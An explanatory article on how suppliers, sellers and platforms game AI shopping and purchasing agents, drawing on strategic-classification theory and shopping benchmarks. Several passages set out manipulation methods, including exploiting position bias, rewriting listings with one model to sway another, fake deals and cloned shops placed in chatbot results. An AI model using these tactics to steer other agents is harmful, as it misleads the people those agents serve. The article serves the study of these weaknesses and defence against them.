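# How suppliers and counterparties game AI agents that learn from past outcomes

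## How does an AI agent that learns from outcomes become open to gaming?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task for someone over many steps with little direction. Most now run on a large language model, a program that learned from huge amounts of text and can use tools such as a search page, a payment service or an email account. A business or a shopper can have an agent find suppliers, haggle with them and place orders. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call an agent in this role a proxy consumer.

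The arrangement has three parties. The principal, as economists call it, is the person or organisation the agent works for. The agent chooses among suppliers, also called counterparties, who gain by being chosen. The principal wants good parts at a fair price and the supplier wants the order, and these aims coincide often enough for trade to work.

The agent also needs a selection rule, which it uses to choose among suppliers based on what it observes about them. A person can write the rule in advance, or the agent can learn it from past results. Learning usually leads to better choices, because nobody knows beforehand which of the many details about a supplier will matter. But it also opens the agent to gaming when suppliers work out what it has learned.

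### Once round the loop

Suppose the principal is a small manufacturer that needs metal brackets. The agent collects offers, each with a price, a delivery date and whatever else it can see about the supplier. It uses its rule to pick one. Some weeks later, the agent records whether the brackets arrived and adjusts the rule.

The outcome an agent learns from often comes late. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), language models ran an online store for a simulated year, passing customers' orders on to wholesale suppliers. The models could see sales at once but learned about product quality only through later refunds and bad reviews, after they had made many more decisions.

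Suppliers learn from outcomes too. They know which of their own offers won and which lost, and sometimes they know who beat them. Keeping the agent's rule secret therefore offers limited protection. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) notes that information about an evaluation leaks through the decisions people see it produce. A supplier may not even need to understand the rule, since it can copy whatever the winners do.

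So the suppliers change something, the agent sees new offers, and the loop begins again with different data. Standard machine learning assumes that the learner doesn't affect its data, an assumption that *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) rejects for markets with strategic participants. Game-playing programs face a similar problem. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) considers a player who tests strategies in practice games against an opponent that also learns. Each game gives the player information about a strategy but also gives the opponent practice in beating it, so past wins can overstate the chance of winning the next game.

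### A small example with numbers

In a hypothetical group of twenty bracket suppliers, ten are well run and ten are badly run. The well-run firms deliver 90 of every 100 orders on time and to specification, while the badly run ones deliver 60. The well-run firms also answer enquiries within the hour because they have someone at the desk, while the badly run ones take a day or more.

The agent starts with no preference and splits 200 orders evenly between suppliers that reply fast and suppliers that reply slowly. Of the 100 orders in each group, 90 turn out well with the fast repliers and 60 with the slow ones. The agent correctly learns that a fast reply predicts a good delivery, and from then on it buys only from firms that reply fast.

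A badly run supplier now gets no orders from the agent. Say an automatic reply service costs the supplier €50 over the time the agent takes to place 100 orders, and each order brings €40 in profit. With the service, the supplier shares the agent's business with ten others and wins about nine of the next hundred orders, for about €360 in profit. It therefore has a clear reason to pay for the service, and so do the other nine badly run firms.

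| Stage | Suppliers that reply fast | Good deliveries per 100 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has learned nothing yet | 10 of 20 | 75 |
| Agent buys only from fast repliers | 10 of 20 | 90 |
| One badly run supplier automates | 11 of 20 | 87 |
| All badly run suppliers automate | 20 of 20 | 75 |

By the last row, the agent does no better than if it chose suppliers at random. No supplier's brackets have got worse, but replies no longer predict deliveries, so the principal loses the 15 extra good deliveries per hundred that it gained when they did.

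More data may not fix this. Suppose all ten firms automate their replies right after the first 200 orders, and the agent then places 100 more. Its log now has 165 good deliveries out of 200 from fast repliers (82.5%) and still 60 out of 100 from slow ones. If the agent pools the whole log, it will keep preferring fast replies. Further orders will pull the 82.5% down towards 75%, but the 60% will not change because nobody replies slowly any more. An excellent new workshop whose owner answers mail in the evening would get no orders.

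Something similar exists in online retail, where sellers can meet a response-time target without resolving a shopper's question. According to Etsy's seller help page *How to Send Messages to Buyers*, an automatic reply to a shopper's first message counts towards the messaging score behind the Star Seller badge. The trade news site EcommerceBytes reported that the badge requires sellers to answer at least 95% of first messages within 24 hours, and that a moderator advised sellers worried about taking a day off to set up an auto-responder. Amazon's *Respond to messages* also sets a 24-hour limit for US sellers but does not accept auto-responders. A seller can still meet the limit with a short note that it is looking into the matter, which Amazon recommends when a quick solution is impossible. Both rules developed around human shoppers, and how sellers treat AI shoppers is a newer question.

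### Gaming, improvement and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four kinds of failure that the law covers. One needs no opponent. If a measure equals the true quality plus random noise, the top scorer has probably been lucky as well as good, and a buyer who picks that scorer should expect quality somewhat lower than the score. A second kind comes from pushing a measure into a range where its old relationship to quality no longer holds, and a third comes from the decision-maker's own interference with the causes at work. The auto-responder is an example of the fourth kind, which Manheim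 and Garrabrant call adversarial, where a party with its own goals breaks the link between the measure and what it stood for.

Suppliers who react to a rule do not always do harm. A supplier that learns the agent favours low defect rates might buy a better machine. A change is gaming if it raises the supplier's chance of being chosen without raising its value to the principal, and improvement if it raises both.

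Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the distinction exact. They start from a person or firm with features *x* facing a scoring rule *f*, which picks the change *a* that makes

*f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*)

as large as possible, where *c* is the cost of the change. Then they ask what happens to the true outcome, as opposed to the score. Take its average after everyone has adapted and subtract its average before. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, in their terms, it encourages gaming. For the brackets, the average across all twenty suppliers is 75 good deliveries per hundred both before and after, so the difference is zero and the verdict is gaming.

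An agent that learns from outcomes is open to gaming when it rewards a signal that accompanies good outcomes without causing them. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more to get hired will become better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if good engineers simply tend to contribute more. The hiring data can look the same in both cases, so a learner that only tracks correlations cannot tell them apart.

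Whether suppliers game a rule also depends on cost. Miller and colleagues show that even a rule based on a symptom of quality can encourage improvement, provided it is cheaper to change the cause along with the symptom than to fake the symptom alone. Before auto-responders, a badly run bracket firm might have had to hire a competent clerk to answer the mail, and the clerk might also have chased late shipments. Rewarding fast replies was reasonable until software made them almost free. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a restaurant on a review site that can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in at its door. Better food improves both its reviews and its check-ins, so a ranking that balances the two strengthens the incentive to cook well.

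"Gaming" here describes the effect on the principal, and it doesn't have to be dishonest. A firm that answers its mail automatically, for example, hasn't lied.

### Three ways to learn, and what a supplier sees of each

The bracket buyer keeps a log of offers and outcomes, and it learns by periodically refitting a model to recalculate which features went with good results. Suppliers cannot read the log or the model's weights. But the model stays the same between refits, so a supplier can send offers that differ only in one detail and see which ones win. After a refit, offers that used to win may fail, and the supplier can learn from that too.

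A bandit algorithm can ignore features altogether. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) describes the standard version, in which the learner picks one of several options each round and sees only that option's reward. A simple bandit buyer keeps a running average of the rewards from each supplier, buys mostly from the supplier with the best average, and occasionally tries the others. Deng and colleagues call a learner "mean-based" if it almost never picks an option whose total past reward is well below another's. Several popular algorithms are mean-based, and predicting their next choice takes little more than knowing the past totals.

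A supplier already has part of that information, because it knows what it delivered. It has to guess at its rivals' averages unless the market publishes ratings, but it can often tell how many bad orders it can ship before a rival overtakes it. For example, a supplier with 45 good deliveries out of 50 can ship six bad orders in a row and still have a higher average than a rival that stays at 80%.

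A language model that works as a buyer often learns by writing itself notes. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran simulated online shops for a year and bought their stock from 576 simulated suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. The models' weights did not change. When a conversation grew too long, the test software deleted the oldest parts, and a model could carry lessons past that point only in a store of at most 20 notes. A note might record the best price the model ever got from a supplier, or the name of a supplier that shipped broken goods.

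Suppliers produce much of what goes into such notes, even though they cannot read them. An agent that opens each negotiation at its best past price also reveals that price to the supplier. This makes sense with an honest supplier, because the best price so far can only move closer to the lowest price the supplier would accept. But in Fan and colleagues' simulation, some fraudulent suppliers refused to go below a floor that was as much as one and a half times the honest one. An agent that bargains hard with them to beat its own past prices closes in on a bad price, while its results look good compared with its record.

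Notes also preserve mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that, in one *MerchantBench* run, a model wrongly inferred that dropping weak products would send more customers to the rest. It kept acting on that belief, and its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. No supplier planted the belief, but a supplier that could plant one in its own favor would presumably benefit for just as long.

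Experience did not reliably protect the models in *E-Commerce Bench* either. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers took a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. These suppliers followed fixed scripts and did not study the buyer, so the increase is not evidence that they adapted. Fan and colleagues do not isolate a cause. However, the models rarely used their notes, which accounted for 2.1% of all tool calls.

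### Regret, best response and Stackelberg value

Game theory has a few standard terms for what a learner and a supplier can gain from each other. Suppose the agent can buy from supplier A, whose work varies in quality, or from supplier B, who is reliably mediocre. Each cell gives the value of one order to the principal, followed by A's profit.

| | Agent buys from A | Agent buys from B |
|---|---|---|
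| A works carefully | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
| A cuts corners | 0, 3 | 2, 0 |

A best response is the action that gives a party the highest payoff, given what the others do. If A works carefully, the agent's best response is to buy from A, which gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 2. If A cuts corners, the agent's best response is to buy from B. Supplier A makes more by cutting corners whenever it has the order. In a single deal, the agent would expect this and buy from B, and A would earn nothing.

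If A commits in advance to always working carefully, it gets every order and earns 1 on each. It can earn more by committing to work carefully on half its orders, chosen at random. The agent then expects 2 from either supplier, and if it breaks the tie in A's favour, A earns an average of 2 per order. This is A's Stackelberg value, which *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains as the most a party can obtain by playing a fixed strategy against a strategic learner. In practice, A would work carefully slightly more than half the time so that it doesn't depend on the tie-break.

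Regret measures how far the agent's earnings fell short of what the best single fixed choice would have earned on the same record. Suppose the agent buys from B ten times and earns 20. If A was careful in eight of those rounds, buying from A every time would have earned 32, so the regret is 12. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

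Having no regret is a weaker guarantee for the principal than it sounds. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a party facing any no-regret learner can secure very nearly its Stackelberg value per round. Suppose A is careful on six orders out of ten and the agent buys all ten from A. The principal gets 24, against 20 from B, so the agent has no regret, even though A could have delivered 40. Regret measures only whether the agent could have chosen better given A's actual behaviour, not how A would have treated a more demanding buyer. Deng and colleagues also show that A cannot push its long-run average above the Stackelberg value when there are only two options, but sometimes can when there are three or more, unless the learner meets the stricter standard of no swap regret.

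### Why a loyal agent is not enough

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves want. Discussions of it often focus on the system's own aims. The bracket buyer has no hidden aims, takes no bribes and follows its instructions exactly, but its principal still gets 75 good deliveries instead of 90.

An agent that learns from outcomes is open to gaming because it cannot act on the principal's interest directly. Hadfield and Koh compare telling an AI what to want to writing a contract, which can never cover every case. The agent relies on a stand-in it can compute, such as a predicted delivery rate, a running average or a line in its notes. The stand-in may have been accurate when the agent learned it, but suppliers with money at stake can then manipulate it, and the more closely the agent follows it, the more reliably they profit.

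Ordinary errors do less damage than gaming. In Hadfield and Koh's account, AI shoppers' mistakes need not distort prices if each shopper is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. They list manipulation by a third party among the things that can change this. A gamed agent errs in favour of whoever gamed it, and a thousand principals who use the same agent may all make the same mistake.

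The principal may also have trouble noticing the gaming if they look only at the year-end balance. The most profitable model in *E-Commerce Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, turned ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million over the simulated year. But it sent more than 18% of its purchasing money to fraudulent suppliers, which put it 16th of 18 on that measure.

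## What do sellers do to the AI agents in use today?

By late 2026, hundreds of millions of people had tried shopping with AI. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites Amazon's figure of 250 million customers who have used its shopping assistant, Rufus. Meta's Muse can also buy things once its user approves. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported Meta's claim that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. On December 2, OpenAI opened a competing agent, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

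These systems increasingly deal with sellers their users have never heard of. Amazon's Shop Direct lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and Amazon's AI can buy tens of millions of them on request (Guo, Xu and Zhang, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, 2026). But when Visa gave agents tasks such as buying a television, they failed nearly half the time (Roberts, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, 2026). In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, according to Crazy Egg's *We Tested 120+ AI Shopping Prompts*.

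A seller may face one of two kinds of AI buyer. The first is a model whose choices follow stable patterns. Its past purchases don't affect later ones, so a seller can work out the patterns once and profit from them until the developer releases a new model. The second is an agent that learns from its own purchases, like the bracket buyer, so each sale can change what it buys next.

### What the models favour

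Purchase logs make it hard to tell why a model chose a product, because highly rated products also tend to sit near the top of the page. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, separates the effects of rating and position with ACES, a mock online shop that displays eight products in a grid. For each shopping trip, the software randomly changes the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and adds tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the software assigns tags at random, any difference in how often the model picks a product with and without a tag is an effect of the tag.

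The researchers summarise the choices with a standard statistical model, the conditional logit. It gives each product *i* a score *U<sub>i</sub>* that adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews. The chance that the agent picks the product is then

*P*(*i*) = exp(*U<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*U<sub>k</sub>*),

where the sum runs over all eight products. With GPT-4.1 as the shopper, for example, an extra 0.1 on a product's rating adds 0.83 to its score. That multiplies its odds by about 2.3, so a product with a 10% chance of selection rises to about 20%. The table gives the same calculation for other changes and models, always starting from 10%.

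| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured cheaper products and products with more reviews. They also favoured the top row, where GPT-4.1 leaned towards the left, Claude the centre and Gemini the right, according to Columbia Business School. Claude picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. The position bias remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, and telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce it.

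These effects give sellers a strong reason to buy a few good reviews, or to win a platform's endorsement by some means other than quality, if they can. With GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 on the rating would let a seller charge 67% more without losing sales. The "Overall Pick" tag would let a seller charge 65% more with GPT-4.1 and 138% more with Gemini.

These exact figures come from models from 2025. Besbes and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview through the same shop and report effects in the same directions, but a seller can't count on the sizes staying the same. In one case, switching to a newer version of Gemini shifted market shares in several categories even though no listing had changed.

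Sales tricks that work on people do not always work on AI models. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common promotional devices on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they influence people, while scarcity cues and struck-through prices had mixed or negative effects. The MIT Media Lab ran over 80,000 shopping experiments on 17 models and found that the models followed simple, brittle rules of thumb. Their choices depended largely on order, rating, price and psychological nudges.

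Hiding information can work too. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they had a vague instruction and inspecting product details carried an artificial cost. A seller with a poor unit price might therefore gain by moving the pack size off the results page, so that a hurried agent misses it.

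Sellers can also gain an advantage by replying quickly, a tactic similar to the bracket suppliers' automatic replies. Affonso cites a study of Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market, in which AI shoppers preferred the first proposal, giving response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

Any of these tactics is more useful to sellers when models prefer the same products, because a tactic that works on one buyer's agent then works on many. Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, asked current models for recommendations in 161 product categories. In 28 of them, every leading model it surveyed put the same product first. For programming, however, Anthropic's models tended to recommend the company's own Claude Code, and OpenAI's tended to recommend its Codex.

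### Rewriting the listing

A listing's text is usually the cheapest thing for a seller to change. Besbes and colleagues tested the effect of changing it by acting as a seller in ACES. In each product category, they first ran 200 shopping trips to see how often a model bought each of the eight products. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold at all, and gave a second model its features, a screenshot of the shop and every product's market share. The second model rewrote the product's description to appeal to the AI shopper, but was told not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trips with the new text and the same shuffles.

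Rewriting a product's text raised its market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three-quarters of the pairs of product category and model, the new text made no statistically significant difference, but a mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and an iPhone cover gained 23.6 with Gemini.

A one-in-four success rate can still be useful to a seller, who can keep trying. If each new rewrite had the same one-in-four chance, five attempts would give a 76% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, since some categories may not respond to wording at all. But sellers can also rent the same model the shoppers use and test rewrites on it privately, at almost no cost.

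The mousepad did not change, so its extra sales look like gaming, but a clearer description could instead have helped the agent recognise a product that suited its principal. The experiment also changed only one seller's text and left its seven rivals' text as it was. If all eight sellers rewrote their listings, much of the gain might cancel out, as it did when every bracket supplier automated its replies.

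Sellers have started to do this outside the laboratory. David Khandrius, an e-commerce consultant, told The Information how Amazon listings are changing as the company puts more AI into its search. He used to cram search terms into titles, such as "travel stroller for beach park super compact airplane overhead". Now the title might be "foldable compact travel stroller", with conversational phrases in the description about taking it to the beach or on a plane.

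Kawin Ethayarajh and Giulio Frey analysed more than six million Etsy listings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*. They measured how much of the information in each listing a given family of language models could use. The amount rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase, and models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba gave nearly identical results. The amount of information that people could use fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

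The timing fits the idea that sellers were writing for machines. Usable information in listings jumped after ChatGPT came out, then dipped, perhaps because sellers realised that the models relied on old training data rather than live listings. It rose again in 2024, when ChatGPT gained a search feature that could read live listings. Art and collectibles showed almost no change, which suggests that sellers held back where customers dislike signs of AI.

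This evidence doesn't show that sellers set out to influence AI shoppers. Ethayarajh and Frey also consider that sellers may have copied successful rivals or used a language model as a stand-in for a human customer. Sellers who had ChatGPT write their listings could have produced the same pattern. Text that a model can use more easily may also help it choose well, so the Etsy data show adaptation but not that shoppers were worse off.

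### Fake deals and fake shops

Other sellers lie outright. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) tested nine models on a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought what Manic calls an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight averaged about 42%. The test first appeared on Manic's own blog, No Hacks, and Search Engine Journal also published it in November.

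Choosing the right model is therefore a safeguard in itself, at least against this deal. But a model that never took one kind of bait may still take another, and a scammer can keep trying new bait on a model whose responses stay the same. The 37% measures how often the models bought. It doesn't show whether a model that remembered being cheated would have bought again.

A scammer who gets a fake shop into an agent's recommendations may not need to fool the agent at the point of purchase. Android Authority, relaying a report in The Guardian, described cloned websites of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. The scam-detection service Ask Silver had found them. Customers who ordered lost their money and exposed their payment details. Russell & Bromley had collapsed in January 2026 and Next had taken it over, but shoppers still looked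 for the old website, so scammers made a copy of it. The name kept its good reputation after the original shop had gone, just as fast replies kept their good record in the bracket buyer's log.

*Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (CBS News, 2026) reported before Black Friday that scammers were using AI to build fake shops. *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (Focal News, 2026) reported that Spokeo found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands, and that Podqi found more than 18% of chatbot answers pointed to fraudulent or invalid websites. "Invalid" could include harmless dead links, so the share that led to fraud may be much smaller.

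### When the platform adapts as well

The platform, not the seller, controls where products appear on a page and which one gets the "Overall Pick" tag. It may earn more by selling good positions than by giving them to good products. Affonso simulated what happens when the platform and its sellers separately learn to profit from the same AI shopper.

The simulated market has one platform, six sellers of different quality and one AI shopper. Each round, the platform decides how far to rank products by quality and how far by what sellers bid for prominence. It also chooses which products get a badge, and whether to display a decoy, an option placed there to make another look better. Sellers choose their bids and how aggressively to tune their descriptions. The shopper then scores each product as

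*U* = α*q* − β*p* + *B*,

where *q* is quality, *p* is price, and α and β are the weights on them. The last term, *B*, adds up the shopper's biases towards high positions, badges, tuned descriptions and products that a decoy favours. The scores become chances of purchase through the same logit formula that ACES uses.

The platform and sellers learn by trial and error using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the reward from each action and increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimates. The platform and sellers never communicate, which distinguishes their behavior from collusion among rival sellers. Affonso ran the market 100 times, for 20,000 rounds each, and measured consumer surplus, defined as the quality of the purchased product minus its price.

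| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (platform ranks by quality) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learn, consumers gain. Better sellers earn higher margins in this market, so they can afford more work on their descriptions, and the extra sales go mostly to good products. Once the platform learns to sell its rankings, a poor seller can buy a prominent position and use a tuned description to get more sales from it. The worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

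If the two effects added up, the loss would be 27.0 minus 9.6, or 17.4%. The actual loss, 37.1%, is more than double that. This comparison overstates the combined effect a little, since much of the gap comes from subtracting a benefit that disappears once the platform changes its ranking. When sellers learn too, consumers lose about ten percentage points more than when only the platform learns, which is still substantial. In all 100 runs, consumers were worse off when both learned than when neither did.

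Affonso calls the platform's ranking a gatekeeper because it matters so much. With the ranking held fixed, seller learning helped consumers even when bids made up two-thirds of the ranking. Seller learning harmed consumers only when the platform ignored quality altogether, cutting consumer surplus by 69%.

How far these results apply to real markets depends on whether real shopping agents share the biases Affonso wrote into the simulated shopper. The size of the position bias comes from ACES, where Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. Position bias alone produces a 29.4% loss in the simulation, and the effect disappears when Affonso removes all the biases. A newer model with a weaker position bias would therefore lose less. The shopper's tastes are also fixed, so it doesn't adjust over 20,000 rounds of purchases even though the purchases get worse.

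### The case for AI shoppers

AI shoppers could also make sellers compete harder, because they can check every shop and find better offers that a person comparing products on one website may never see. A seller that cuts its price in response has adapted to the agent in a way that benefits the principal.

Guo and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when this happens. It has three products, A (the best), B (in the middle) and C (the most basic). A platform sells two of them and an outside shop sells the third. Without AI, shoppers see only the platform's two products and give too much weight to whichever of price or quality stands out. An AI assistant compares all three with what the shopper wants and shortlists the best two, and the shopper chooses between them. With full delegation, an AI agent picks the best one and the shopper only approves the purchase.

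If the platform sells A and C, adding the assistant lowers both prices, because B now competes with each of them. If the platform sells A and B instead, the assistant can raise both prices. The assistant shows B to some shoppers beside A and to others beside C, but B's seller has to charge everyone the same. Suppose 60 shoppers would pay €40 for B and another 40 would pay only €20. The model assumes no production costs, so B earns €2,400 at €40 and €2,000 at €20. Its seller therefore keeps the price at €40 and loses the shoppers who would pay only €20.

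Delegating to an agent can also raise prices. A human shopper may underrate quality, but an agent gives it full weight, so the seller of A can charge more if the newly visible C is a weak substitute.

Some shoppers lose even when prices fall and the assistant ranks every product correctly. In the example below, the platform sells A and C, and the second column lists each product's value in euros to a hypothetical shopper.

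| Product | Worth to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with assistant | Net value with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 58 | 42 |
| B | 80 | not shown | 42 | 38 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 18 | 12 |

Suppose the shopper feels price differences 1.5 times as strongly as they should. Without AI, A costs €40 more than C, which feels like €60, but its extra quality is worth €70. The shopper buys A and comes out €40 ahead. With AI, the assistant correctly shortlists A and B. A costs €16 more than B, which feels like €24, but its extra quality is worth only €20. The shopper switches to B and comes out €38 ahead, €2 worse off than before, even though A is still on the list and has become cheaper.

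Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. Consumers as a group can still gain, and delegation removes this mistake because the agent makes the comparison. But the model assumes an AI that knows its principal's preferences and ranks products by their true value. Sellers can change only their prices, and no wording, badge or fake shop can sway the ranking. The experiments on real AI models suggest that these assumptions are the weakest part of the case for AI shoppers, although the case would be stronger if AI models ranked products more accurately.

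### Agents that remember their purchases

An agent that learns from its own purchases has a defence that the shoppers in ACES and Affonso's simulation lack. If the mousepad with the clever description falls apart, the agent can record the failure and buy another brand next time. This only helps with repeat purchases, so it protects a manufacturer that orders brackets every week more than a household that may buy one mousepad in three years. A developer could pool results across millions of customers, which would catch a bad product sooner but would also give sellers a single shared record to influence.

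Memory also makes the seller's research harder. A seller can test tactics on a copy of a public model, but the copy won't contain the notes a particular agent has built up. The seller has to experiment on real orders instead, and a failed experiment may go on the seller's record. But the seller can also shape what the agent learns with a few good early deliveries, which isn't possible with a model whose preferences are fixed.

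In each experiment described so far, only one side could adapt to the other. In ACES a seller adapts, but every shopping trip is separate. The buyers in Fan and colleagues' simulated year could keep notes on their suppliers, but the suppliers followed fixed scripts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) comes closer in some respects, although the AI was the seller. A version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes and other goods at a substantial loss. The employees could come back and try another argument, but Claude's mistakes are little guide to how an AI buyer would learn from bad deliveries.

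Researchers could adapt ACES to test an agent that learns against a seller that adapts. They would run the 200 shopping trips in sequence, tell the agent how each purchase turned out, and let a seller change its product's description, price or quality between trips. Comparing that agent with one whose memory they wiped after each trip would show whether remembering protects the principal or gives the seller more to exploit.

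## What happens when suppliers can change the features the agent scores?

An agent that expects suppliers to react to its scoring rule can account for their reaction when choosing the rule. Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies such rules, and its standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper starts with the example of a school choosing pupils. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so the number of books at home should help the school choose. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the school uses this number can buy books that nobody reads.

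The model is a game with two moves. First the agent publishes a rule *f*, which accepts or rejects suppliers by their features. Then a supplier with true features *x* decides which features *x*′ to show, and picks the ones that make

*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

as large as possible, the same balance of reward against cost that Miller and colleagues use. The agent wants to accept suppliers whose true features deserve it. Both sides know the costs, so the agent can work out how suppliers will respond to any rule before it commits to one.

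### A bar of 70 and a bar of 90

Suppose an agent scores suppliers from 1 to 100, and only those with a true score of 70 or more are worth buying from, so it accepts any supplier that shows at least 70. A contract is worth 20 to a supplier, and each faked point costs 1. A supplier with a true score of 60 will spend 10 on faking to win the contract. A supplier at 50 would spend 20 and break even, and one below 50 would lose money. So every supplier with a true score above 50 passes, as do those at exactly 50 if they are willing to break even.

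If the agent raises its cutoff to 90, only suppliers with a true score of 70 or more can afford to reach it. The agent again accepts exactly the suppliers it should, even though many of the scores it sees are false. But a good supplier with a true score of 70 now has to spend 20 on faking, the full value of the contract.

The table shows the results with one supplier at each whole score from 1 to 100, so that 31 of them are qualified.

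| Bar | Suppliers that pass | Unqualified among them | Average cost for a qualified supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 51 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 41 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 90 | 31 | 0 | 6.8 |

Suppliers spend a total of 210 on faking whether the bar is 70 or 90, but the unqualified suppliers spend it when the bar is 70 and the qualified ones spend it when the bar is 90.

An agent that learns only from past deliveries will tend to settle on 70, because good suppliers began there before anyone faked a score. To reach 90, it also needs the cost of faking a point and the value of a contract.

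When an agent uses many features instead of one score, the difficulty of finding the best rule depends on the cost of changing those features. Hardt and colleagues show that finding it is easy if the cost of moving between two profiles is just the difference in their price, as when a family goes from 50 books to 100. The agent can then rank profiles by how expensive they are to reach, and only has to find the cut-off. For costs without that structure, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar limit for the less demanding goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve. No fast method can always find such a rule unless P and PLS, two classes of computing problems that most researchers think are different, turn out to be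 the same.

### Who pays for the stricter bar

The last column of the table shows the average amount that a qualified candidate must spend to be accepted, which Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. Assuming that looking better always costs more, they prove that making an agent more accurate than it is with the naive bar always increases this burden. The most accurate bar has the highest burden of any bar worth considering. They recommend choosing a bar between the naive one and the most accurate one. For example, a bar of 80 lets in ten unqualified suppliers, but its burden is about three-quarters lower than that of the 90 bar.

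This also matters to the principal's own interests, because suppliers that must spend 20 to look good enough may add it to their prices. Milli and colleagues also point out that a qualified candidate facing a high cost may not take part. A buyer that loses good bidders this way may never find out.

The burden is also uneven if some suppliers can fake more cheaply than others. Suppose a large firm pays 1 to inflate its score by a point and a small workshop pays 2. For a contract worth 20, the large firm can add 20 points and the workshop only 10. To accept only suppliers with true scores of at least 70, the agent would need a bar of 90 for large firms and 80 for workshops. If it sets a single bar of 85, it accepts large firms with true scores as low as 65 and rejects workshops with true scores below 75.

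No single bar avoids this problem. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove that any bar a sensible buyer would choose can wrongly accept candidates who fake easily and wrongly reject those who find faking hard, but never the reverse. Separate bars would solve the problem, but Hu and colleagues rule them out because decision-makers can rarely treat social groups differently, and the law often forbids it. A company buying brackets has more freedom to set a lower bar for workshops, provided that it knows how much harder faking is for them and large firms can't pose as workshops.

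Subsidizing disadvantaged suppliers can also leave them worse off. In one numerical example from Hu and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 1, and candidates in the high-cost group deserve acceptance from 0.3 upwards. Without a subsidy, the best cutoff is about 0.398, which accepts exactly the members of that group who deserve it. The decision-maker then offers to pay 44% of the group's costs of raising their scores. Because candidates can now raise their scores further, the decision-maker moves the cutoff to about 0.546. Those between 0.3 and 0.348 are no longer accepted, and the others pay more than before despite the subsidy. The low-cost group is also worse off, so only the decision-maker gains. A buyer that pays part of small suppliers' certification fees could do the same harm if it then demands more certificates.

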